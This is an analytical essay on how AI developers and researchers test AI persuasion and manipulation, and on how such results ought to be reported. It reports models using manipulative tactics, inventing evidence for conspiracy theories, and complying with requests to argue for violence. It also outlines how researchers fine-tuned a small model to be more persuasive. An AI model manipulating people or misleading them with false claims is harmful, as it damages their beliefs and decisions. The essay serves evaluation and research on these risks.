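Google compares a model's test results with alert thresholds, which it sets below the dangerous level to get a warning before a model reaches it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example from hacking. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic. It solved none of them from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was still below the dangerous level. For manipulation, the report gives no value for the alert threshold, only the conclusion that the results were not near it.

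The manipulation test had 610 participants in the UK. Much like Google DeepMind's later study of 10,101 people, it compared the models with information cards and reported results as odds ratios. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other.

If an alert threshold were stated as an odds ratio, it would depend heavily on how convincing the cards are. In the later study, cards flipped 31% of opposing beliefs about policy and 46% about health supplements. With a threshold odds ratio of 5, an AI would have to flip 69% of opposing beliefs about policy or 81% about health supplements to trigger an alert. A developer who used more convincing cards would therefore get fewer alerts from the same model.

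Comparing a model with its predecessor has a different weakness, because a series of small increases can go undetected. Suppose each new model moves opinion by 3 points more than the last, and the test can reliably detect only differences of 10 points. No model will look significantly more persuasive than the one before it, even after four releases have added 12 points. The comparison with cards should reveal the increase if the alert threshold stays the same. But Google allows itself to change a threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. That is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but outsiders can check the decision only if they know both the old and new thresholds.

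Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, criticize the size of the test. They note that the odds of changing people's beliefs were about twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with its predecessor, but that some error bars covered almost the whole chart. They conclude that the new model is most likely more persuasive. That conclusion is a little too strong, since estimates this imprecise can easily double by chance, but they are right that the result is only weak evidence that persuasiveness did not increase. The two groups in Google's chart had 421 and 189 people. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Small samples make effects harder to detect, which keeps most research teams from showing what they hope to show but makes a reassuring result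 more likely in a safety test.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, including threat models and independent testing, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the company's experiments as a way to measure manipulation in the real world, but notes that behavior in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it.

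Google could still release a model that reached the level if safeguards made the risk acceptable. In deciding, it would consider, among other factors, whether rival models with weaker safeguards can already do the same. It also recommends less protection against theft for such a model than for one that greatly speeds up AI research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

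### OpenAI's percentile

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated medium could write roughly as persuasively as a typical human author. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that was still rated high after safeguards.

One of OpenAI's tests used r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. OpenAI collected human replies from the forum and had its models respond to the same posts. Evaluators rated how persuasive each reply was on a five-point scale, without knowing which were human. A model's percentile is the probability that a random reply from it is rated higher than a random human one. By early 2025, OpenAI's leading models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and OpenAI rated them medium risk for persuasion.

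The percentile depends on who happens to post. Suppose a model beats 70% of careful replies and all of the throwaway ones. If 40% of the human replies are throwaway, the model scores:

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82

If 90% are throwaway, the same model scores 97 and counts as superhuman. People who post on the forum are also neither a random sample of the public nor professional persuaders.

The evaluators also judged the quality of the arguments, not whether they changed anyone's mind. A percentile shows how often the AI wins but not by how much. If every human reply moved readers by less than 2 points out of 100 and every AI reply moved them by 2.1, the AI would be at the 100th percentile and still have very little influence. No percentile could have justified a critical rating, because writing better arguments than every Reddit user doesn't show that a model can make almost anyone act against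 their own interest.

OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability is now tracked only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

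Persuasion does not clearly meet the last criterion, because influence campaigns usually take time and people can change their minds back. Google justified lighter security with a similar observation but kept testing. OpenAI made its decision after recent models had already reached medium, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on the new list of capabilities for further research.

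Mowshowitz has a point. The percentile was a poor measure, but OpenAI could have replaced it with an experiment. Rules against political campaigning may reduce misuse, but they don't show whether a new model is more persuasive than the previous one.

### Anthropic's study and the EU's code

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2024, participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it by a person or a model, and rated it again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, were about as persuasive as those by people, and newer models were generally more persuasive than older ones. To check whether ratings would drift regardless of the argument, Anthropic also had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly moved, but this is a weak check because people are surer of such facts than of the unfamiliar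 policy questions in the main experiment, so their answers would drift less anyway.

The result didn't contribute to a danger rating. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to make commitments about it.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for risks of harmful manipulation, along with weapons, hacking and loss of control. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed, so OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation about three months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework. xAI also signed the safety chapter, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation.

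For each of these risks, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. This is stricter than a definition without numbers. But the company chooses the tiers, the test and the comparator, so two companies could rate the same model differently while both following the code.

The AI Act also bans systems whose deceptive or manipulative techniques lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. To prove this, a regulator has to estimate what people would have decided without the system, and a control group provides that estimate.

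### When a model plays the persuadee

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also test models on other models. In one of OpenAI's earlier tests, a model posing as a con artist tried to get money from another model that had been told it had $100. Google simulates conversations in which a second chatbot plays a person with a decision to make, and counts how often the tested model tries to manipulate it. In this test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to.

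Simulating the persuadee is reasonable for counting tactics, because the tactics are in the model's own messages. It is much riskier for measuring effects. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so a simulated persuadee may be too easy to persuade. It may also be too hard to persuade, for instance if its developer trained it to reject conspiracy theories. Unlike a person, it never loses interest, leaves the conversation or asks a friend for a second opinion.

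Researchers can check a simulation by running the same test on people. When Dezfouli and colleagues did this, their simulation overstated the adversary's success (76.4%, compared with 70% for real people), even though the task had only two options and no conversation. A chatbot told to act like an undecided voter can go wrong in far more ways. It might rank models correctly but exaggerate every effect. That would be enough to choose which models to test on people, but not to decide that a model is safe.

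### The same model with different instructions

A model's persuasiveness depends on its size, training and instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied all three across 19 models. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Telling a model to persuade with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. Training models specifically to persuade made them as much as 51% more persuasive, and it made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

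The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. When the researchers combined the features that made AI most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and the share of inaccurate claims rose from 16% to 30%. A company that tests its model with ordinary instructions could therefore report only about 60% of the effect that someone else could achieve. Under its framework, Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the tools and enhancements that users are likely to add. No developer can do this fully for a model that others can download and retrain.

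*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) describes a smaller experiment that separated the stages of such training. The researchers trained a small open model first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. They included the first stage partly because the original model refused to make texts more persuasive. The arguments came from Anthropic's 2024 study, so data from research into the risks of persuasion helped make a model more persuasive.

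The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The table shows the average change in their opinions.

| Text | Change in opinion | Change minus neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 | 0 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Same model after persuasion training | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Same model after training on pairs | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

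Dalmiere and colleagues report that persuasion training increased attitude change by 73%, from 0.103 to 0.178 scale points. But the attitudes of people who read the neutral text also changed, by 0.056 points. After subtracting that change, the effect rose from 0.046 to 0.122, an increase of more than 160%. Both percentages describe the same gain of about 0.076 points.

The gain is also small. On a five-point scale it was 0.076, equivalent to about 2 points out of 100. The standardized effect of 0.30 is not directly comparable to the 0.36 of Kalla's overt conversation, because Dalmiere and colleagues divided by the spread of people's changes, averaged over ten issues, rather than the spread of their opinions. The final stage of training made no significant difference, though the data are consistent with a further gain of up to about 0.06. The team did not preregister the study.

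GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text, even though it was told to persuade the reader and had personal information about them. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, a model also called GPT-4 was at least as persuasive as people. A developer who had run only the first test might have concluded that GPT-4 could not persuade anyone.

### Persuading people of the truth

A large effect isn't necessarily harmful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. The next table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction, on a 0 to 100 scale, in the first three experiments.

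| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |

These experiments had no control group, but participants started near the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean should be small. In the first two, the AI was about equally good at spreading and correcting false beliefs. Under a threshold based only on effect size, both uses would count as equally dangerous, and a company could exceed the threshold by building an unusually good fact-checker.

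Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favor of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely changed its effect against them. Part of the reason is that the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory:

average effect = share that argue for it × their effect + share that don't × their effect

The AI argued for the theory in 85.2% of these conversations. In the rest, it refused, and belief fell by 14.4 points. For the average to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points when the AI argued for the theory. So the refusals account for a little under half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55, and weaker arguments account for the remainder.

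The remaining 7.8 points are a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by making it accurate. The AI could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which a monitor that checks one claim at a time would miss.

A fourth experiment tested newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after the AI argued for it. Judged on belief alone, the AI would have seemed about as good at spreading conspiracy theories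 as at stopping them.

The harm was also reversible, at least at first. In the first experiment, people who had a second conversation correcting the AI's false claims ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Outside an experiment, few people who are misled would be corrected so soon.

### Tests of willingness

Researchers can't ethically try to persuade real people to join a terrorist group. FAR.AI, a research organization, instead tests whether models will try. Its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of something, and another model judges whether the first one tried.

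In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI reported how often models tried to persuade people on topics that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as violence and human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%. Small changes had large effects on Gemini 3 Pro. Its rate was about 90% when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the instructions lowered its rate to 75%.

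These results are useful because a model that refuses can't persuade, and the GPT and Claude results show that developers can bring compliance close to zero. Compliance is also easier to reduce than persuasive ability, because a company can train a model to refuse terrorist recruitment without making it worse at explaining vaccines.

A test that counts attempts to persuade doesn't measure whether they succeed, so a clumsy argument gets the same score as a brilliant one. The simulated user's reaction also shows little about how a person would respond. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, yet Google found no significant increase in its effect on people. In the conspiracy experiment, 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims in favor of the theories were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude moved belief further.

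A low score for willingness can also give false reassurance. Removing a model's safeguards makes it willing, and the danger then depends on how persuasive it is. Willingness can also vary by subject. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for violence in FAR.AI's test, but its successor argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

### Precaution and thresholds that nothing can cross

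One argument for acting on thin evidence is that experiments can miss effects that matter. An effect far too small for Google's test of 610 people to detect could still matter in a close election. Researchers can't test the most dangerous topics, so a lack of evidence about them is little evidence of safety. Developers also need time to build safeguards, and once they release a model's weights for download, they can't take them back.

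Precaution also has drawbacks. An AI that can't argue persuasively can't talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into seeing a doctor. And if thin evidence can justify restrictions, no result will ever be enough to lift them. A company that takes precaution seriously therefore needs to decide which results would be reassuring as well as which would be alarming.

The opposite problem is a threshold that no test result can cross. An experiment can show that a chatbot gets more petition signatures than a set of cards, but experts have to judge whether that advantage would lead to severe harm on a large scale. If the company employs those experts and doesn't say what would change their minds, outsiders learn very little from a finding of "level not reached".

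Google could reply that nobody waits for a biological attack before rating a model as dangerous, and that tests for weapons and hacking also rely on judgment. That is true, but a model that breaks into a test network has done much of what a real attacker would do, while the path from a petition signature to severe harm is longer and much less certain. Google could also argue that any threshold chosen now would be arbitrary because research on manipulation is so new, and that developers might train their models to stay just below it.

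Those reasons favor a provisional number over no number. An alert threshold only has to be low enough to prompt a closer look, and doesn't have to mark the point where a model becomes dangerous. When Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking, Google ran harder tests, concluded that the model was below the dangerous level, and released it.

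## What should a report state before its claim can be interpreted?

Readers can allow for a weak baseline or convert an effect to another unit only if the report includes the necessary details, and many reports on AI influence leave some out. Clinical trial reports had the same problem, so scientists and journal editors created reporting standards that list what every paper should state. Persuasion researchers can borrow from these standards.

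### Existing standards

The best-known standard is CONSORT, which dates from 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists 30 items for reports of randomized trials. Researchers should describe the comparator in enough detail for others to reproduce it, say when they measured each outcome, explain how they chose the sample size and give an interval showing the precision of each effect estimate. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect, which would prevent much of the confusion over odds ratios.

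A review covering 16,604 trials found that journals endorsing CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. Journals were not randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT, and those that endorsed it may already have been more careful, so Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove CONSORT caused the improvement.

*Reporting randomised trials of social and psychological interventions* (Montgomery, Grant and colleagues, 2018) extended an earlier version of CONSORT to treatments that work through people's thoughts, behavior or relationships. Two of its additions are especially useful for AI persuasion. Researchers should report how many people they approached and why some didn't take part, which gives a first idea of how many would engage outside a study. They should also report any involvement by the treatment's developer, which matters here because AI companies often test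 their own models.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for AI developers' reports on dangerous capabilities. Under these criteria, developers should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. They should also state which safeguards were active and what evidence would overturn their conclusion. This first version covers sets of questions and tasks about chemical and biological weapons, not experiments with people.

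The closest existing guide is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which has 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people. It includes a one-sentence template for stating results and says that a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. But it mainly covers how well people perform tasks with AI, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

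Akbulut and colleagues, who study persuasion, advise testing a model in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use it. They also advise measuring how often the model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well those tactics work.

### One sentence for every claim

This reference proposes that every claim about AI influence should fit the following sentence:

*This system, set up this way, changed this outcome in these people by this much (with an interval), relative to this comparator, after this delay.*

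The table gives the reason for each part.

| Part | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model and version | Newer models can be much more persuasive than older ones |
| Set-up | Instructions, extra training, safeguards, length of conversation | Better instructions and training can raise an effect by more than half |
| Outcome | The question, choice or action, and its scale | A change of opinion is weak evidence of a change in behavior |
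| People | Who they were, how many, how the team recruited and paid them | Paid participants finish conversations that others would ignore |
| Amount | Result for each group, absolute difference, interval | Readers can then work out every other unit |
| Comparator | What the comparison group did, or how the team calculated the baseline | The same result can look large next to chance and tiny next to a simple rule |
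| Delay | Time from the attempt at influence to the measurement | An effect on opinions can lose most of its size within months |

The form in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has most of these parts, but it gives the study period instead of the delay before measurement. A two-month experiment may measure each person's opinion ten minutes after a conversation.

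A report should state the results for each group, because an odds ratio of 1.5 alone could mean a rise from 40% to 50% or from 2% to 3%.

### What else to report

A report should list all the prompts, models, issues and outcomes that the team tried, including those it dropped, because the best of 20 prompts will usually look better than it is. It should also explain how the team chose its issues, because the choice can change the result a lot. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human persuaders, AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes an experiment on issues where AI had been unusually persuasive in earlier research. That was sensible for testing whether a disclosure weakens persuasion, since there had to be some persuasion to weaken, but the results can't show how persuasive AI is on a typical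 issue.

A report that compares AI with people should describe those people and how they prepared. *Position* reviews 115 human baselines used in AI testing and argues that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good example because one table lists each group's pay, bonuses, notice, preparation and practice. Readers can see, for instance, that the elite debaters had about eight paid hours to research the issues and the tournament winners had none.

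Readers also need to know how many people dropped out of each group, who paid for the test, and whether the developer could delay or block publication.

### Rewriting "70% of the time"

"The AI manipulates people 70% of the time" leaves out almost everything in the proposed sentence. The result behind it, from the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, would read as follows:

*A neural network that was trained on other people's choices and controlled when each of two squares paid a cent raised the share of choices going to a target square by 20 percentage points (rough 95% interval 17 to 23) among 157 people on Mechanical Turk, relative to choosing at random, during one session of 100 choices.*

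The interval assumes that choices varied as much between people as in the later study of a hand-written rule. The new sentence is long and dull, but it gives the difference from chance and describes the task. It drops "manipulates", which suggests lies or emotional pressure, when the network only timed rewards. A reader can also see that nobody measured whether the effect lasted.

A fair report would also mention the hand-written rule's result. If there is room for only one line, "AI steered clicks in a simple game about as well as a hand-written rule" is accurate enough.

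### Six claims and the evidence they need

Two results can both fit the claim that AI can influence people but support very different conclusions about danger. The next table separates six claims, roughly in order of strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The AI has an effect | A randomized control group with a neutral task |
| 2. It beats a cheap non-AI method | People randomly assigned to a leaflet, video or simple rule with the same goal |
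| 3. It beats skilled people | Experienced, motivated persuaders with time to prepare, in a medium that suits them |
| 4. The effect lasts | A follow-up of both groups, after as long as the harm would take |
| 5. It occurs under ordinary exposure | Randomly assigned people who use AI as they normally would and are free to ignore it |
| 6. It could cause severe harm at a plausible scale | Estimates of reach, lasting effect and harm per decision, compared with what would happen without the AI |

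The claims are only roughly ordered, because a later one can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, an AI that persuades less well than a canvasser could still do severe harm if it is cheap and reaches millions of people. A report should therefore give a result for each claim or say that the team didn't test it. If it names only the strongest claim that a model satisfies, readers can't tell which other claims failed or weren't tested.

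Here is how four studies compare, including Chen and colleagues' 2026 test of seven models and Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert persuaders. A dash means that no result described so far bears on the claim.

| Claim | Kalla | Chen and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect | Yes for overt persuasion, unclear for stealth | Yes | No neutral control group | Yes |
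| 2. Beats a cheap method | – | Yes, an advertisement on immigration | Yes for beliefs on policy and finance, mixed on health | – |
| 3. Beats skilled people | – | – | – | Yes, in typed conversations |
| 4. Lasts | – | – | – | A little for opinions, not detectably for donations |
| 5. Ordinary exposure | Very small or none | – | – | – |
| 6. Severe harm | – | – | – | – |

No single study covers more than three of the claims, and combining results from different studies is risky. An AI beat expert persuaders in one experiment, and a different AI, a stealth chatbot, had little effect in another. Together, these results don't show that a superhuman persuader fails in ordinary use.

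The last row is empty because researchers can't cause severe harm in order to measure it, so they have to estimate it. Suppose 5 million parents use a chatbot, 2% of them ask it about vaccines, and a biased version would stop 3 in every 100 of those who ask from vaccinating a child. That is 3,000 families. If videos from the same campaign would have stopped 2,500 of them anyway, the chatbot adds 500. All four inputs are uncertain, and a 20% error in the 2,500 could double the answer or reduce it to zero. A report should show which input its conclusion depends on most.

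### The smallest effect that would matter

Whether an experiment detects an effect depends partly on how many people take part, so it can detect an effect too small to matter or miss a dangerous one. Researchers should therefore decide before a test on the smallest effect they would care about, called the smallest effect size of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with back pain mark how much it hurts on a 100 mm line, and they say they feel slightly better when the mark moves by about 9 mm. A treatment that moves it by 2 mm may have a statistically significant effect, but patients wouldn't notice it.

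People can't report whether a change in their own opinion is dangerous, so researchers have to start from the harm and calculate the smallest effect that could cause it. In a hypothetical election where one candidate leads by 10,000 votes, 5,001 people switching to the other candidate would change the winner. The smallest effect that matters is then about 0.5 percentage points for a chatbot that reaches 1 million voters, and about 5 points for one that reaches 100,000. A company with more users therefore needs a stricter limit, even if its model is no more persuasive than a rival's.

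The limit also depends on values. Someone who thinks any covert influence on an election is unacceptable will want a limit close to zero, while someone who compares AI with legal advertising might accept several points. Researchers can't settle that disagreement, but they should state their limit and their reasons before seeing the data. Otherwise, a company that finds an effect of 4 points will be tempted to decide that only effects above 5 matter.

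### Testing a claim of safety

A non-significant result shows only that a test failed to detect an effect, not that the effect is small. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a method for showing that it is small. Researchers set an upper and a lower limit based on the smallest effect of interest, then run two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out effects above the upper limit and effects below the lower one. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, both are significant if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

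Someone who claims that a model is not dangerously persuasive needs only the upper limit. The table applies a limit of 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale to four invented results.

| Estimated effect | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Is the effect below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 to 6 | No | Unclear |
| 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | Yes | Unclear |
| 5 | 3.8 to 6.2 | Yes | No |

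The second result is much better evidence of safety, because the first is consistent with an effect twice the limit. Yet a company could truthfully describe the first as "no significant effect" and the second as "a significant effect".

The same problem affects comparisons between models. In Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro against its predecessor, even an estimated difference of zero would be consistent with a true increase of about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Whether such a result would be reassuring depends on the smallest increase that would matter, which Google did not state.

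Equivalence testing also improves developers' incentives by giving them a reason to recruit more people, since a small test will usually fail to rule out a dangerous effect.

### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually want a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. For a comparison of two equal groups with the usual 5% two-sided threshold, the number of people they need is:

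people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the expected effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by d squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting Kalla's overt effect (d = 0.36) takes about 121 people per group, and detecting the stealth effect (d = 0.034) takes about 13,600.

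Asking people for their opinion before the conversation reduces these numbers. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of r, the first rating accounts for a share r² of the variation in the final one, and researchers can remove that share:

people per group = (15.7 / d²) × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the first rating accounts for 64% of the variation, so the test needs only 36% as many people.

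| Expected effect (d) | People per group without a first rating | With a first rating (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 121 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 4,900 |

Kalla's experiment had about 1,050 people per group, far too few to detect an effect of 0.034 reliably even with a good first rating. It can still support a claim that stealth persuasion is weak if the top of the 90% interval is below the smallest effect that matters, say 0.1. Without a first rating, the top would be about 0.106, just over the limit. With a first rating that had a correlation of 0.8 with the final rating, it would be about 0.077, low enough to support the claim.

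*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, though it allows a looser one for very large preregistered studies. The stricter threshold would raise the required sample sizes from 121 to about 205 and from 13,600 to about 23,000. It makes sense for claims to have found an effect because it reduces false alarms, but in a safety test it would also make a dangerous effect easier to miss. A cautious regulator should apply the strict threshold to the claim that a model is safe.

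The same guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when researchers have no better estimate. A test with a sample chosen to detect an effect that large would almost certainly miss a stealth effect like Kalla's. For safety tests, researchers should base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter, rather than the effect they expect. They also need about four times as many people to test whether an effect differs between groups, such as older and younger users.

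### Cost, delay, ethics and misuse

Large tests are expensive, but less so than developers might suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their lay persuaders £12 an hour. At that rate, paying the person being persuaded for a 14-minute conversation would cost £2.80. Two groups of 121 people would cost about £700, two groups of 4,900 about £27,000 and two groups of 13,600 about £76,000, plus fees and time for questionnaires. A leading AI company can easily afford this for a major model. Many university teams can't, so a rule that only large studies may be published would exclude their work.

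Under the proposed standard, a small team can report an imprecise result instead of running a large study, as long as it says which effects the data can't rule out. Reporting also takes little effort. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers could meet many of the criteria in their own reporting standard in a few sentences. Their follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports with that standard, partly to learn which criteria are hard to meet. Persuasion researchers should do the same with any standard of their own before a regulator makes it compulsory.

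Delay is a more serious objection. A test of immediate effects can be quick, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* ran an experiment with 1,500 people in six days. But a company might replace a model before a ten-month follow-up is finished. Developers can reasonably release a model before then if they publish the immediate result, use retention from earlier models as a provisional estimate and commit to a date for publishing the measured retention. This works less well for downloadable models, which a company can't withdraw if the follow-up turns out badly.

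A report should say how its task differs from the harm it stands for, because ethics limits what researchers can test. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they used fictitious supplements and small sums of money. Afterwards, they required participants to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz about the study. A model that can sell a fictitious supplement might not be able to talk someone out of cancer treatment, because that person has more to lose and can ask a doctor.

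Correcting participants afterwards also conflicts with measuring persistence. Researchers who correct a false belief straight away can't learn how long it would have lasted, but waiting ten months to correct it leaves people misled for that time. They can avoid this by measuring persistence on questions where reasonable people disagree, or on true claims, but belief in false claims may fade at a different rate. For the most harmful topics, claim 4 may have to rest on indirect evidence indefinitely.

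Detailed reports can also help people who want to manipulate others. The effect, interval and comparator are of little use to them, but a tested prompt or a set of successful conversations could save them months of work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, lists information that evaluators may need to withhold, including safety-critical datasets and insights that could help malicious users. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, instead of publishing them. That body then confirms in the published report that it has seen them.

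In a persuasion study, a company could publish a general description of its prompt ("told to use facts and personal stories") and give the exact wording to an independent body. The company should also share the prompts it tried and dropped, so the body can check how the final one was chosen. Other teams still couldn't repeat the experiment without the exact wording, so the independent body should rerun it with new participants when a safety decision depends on the result.
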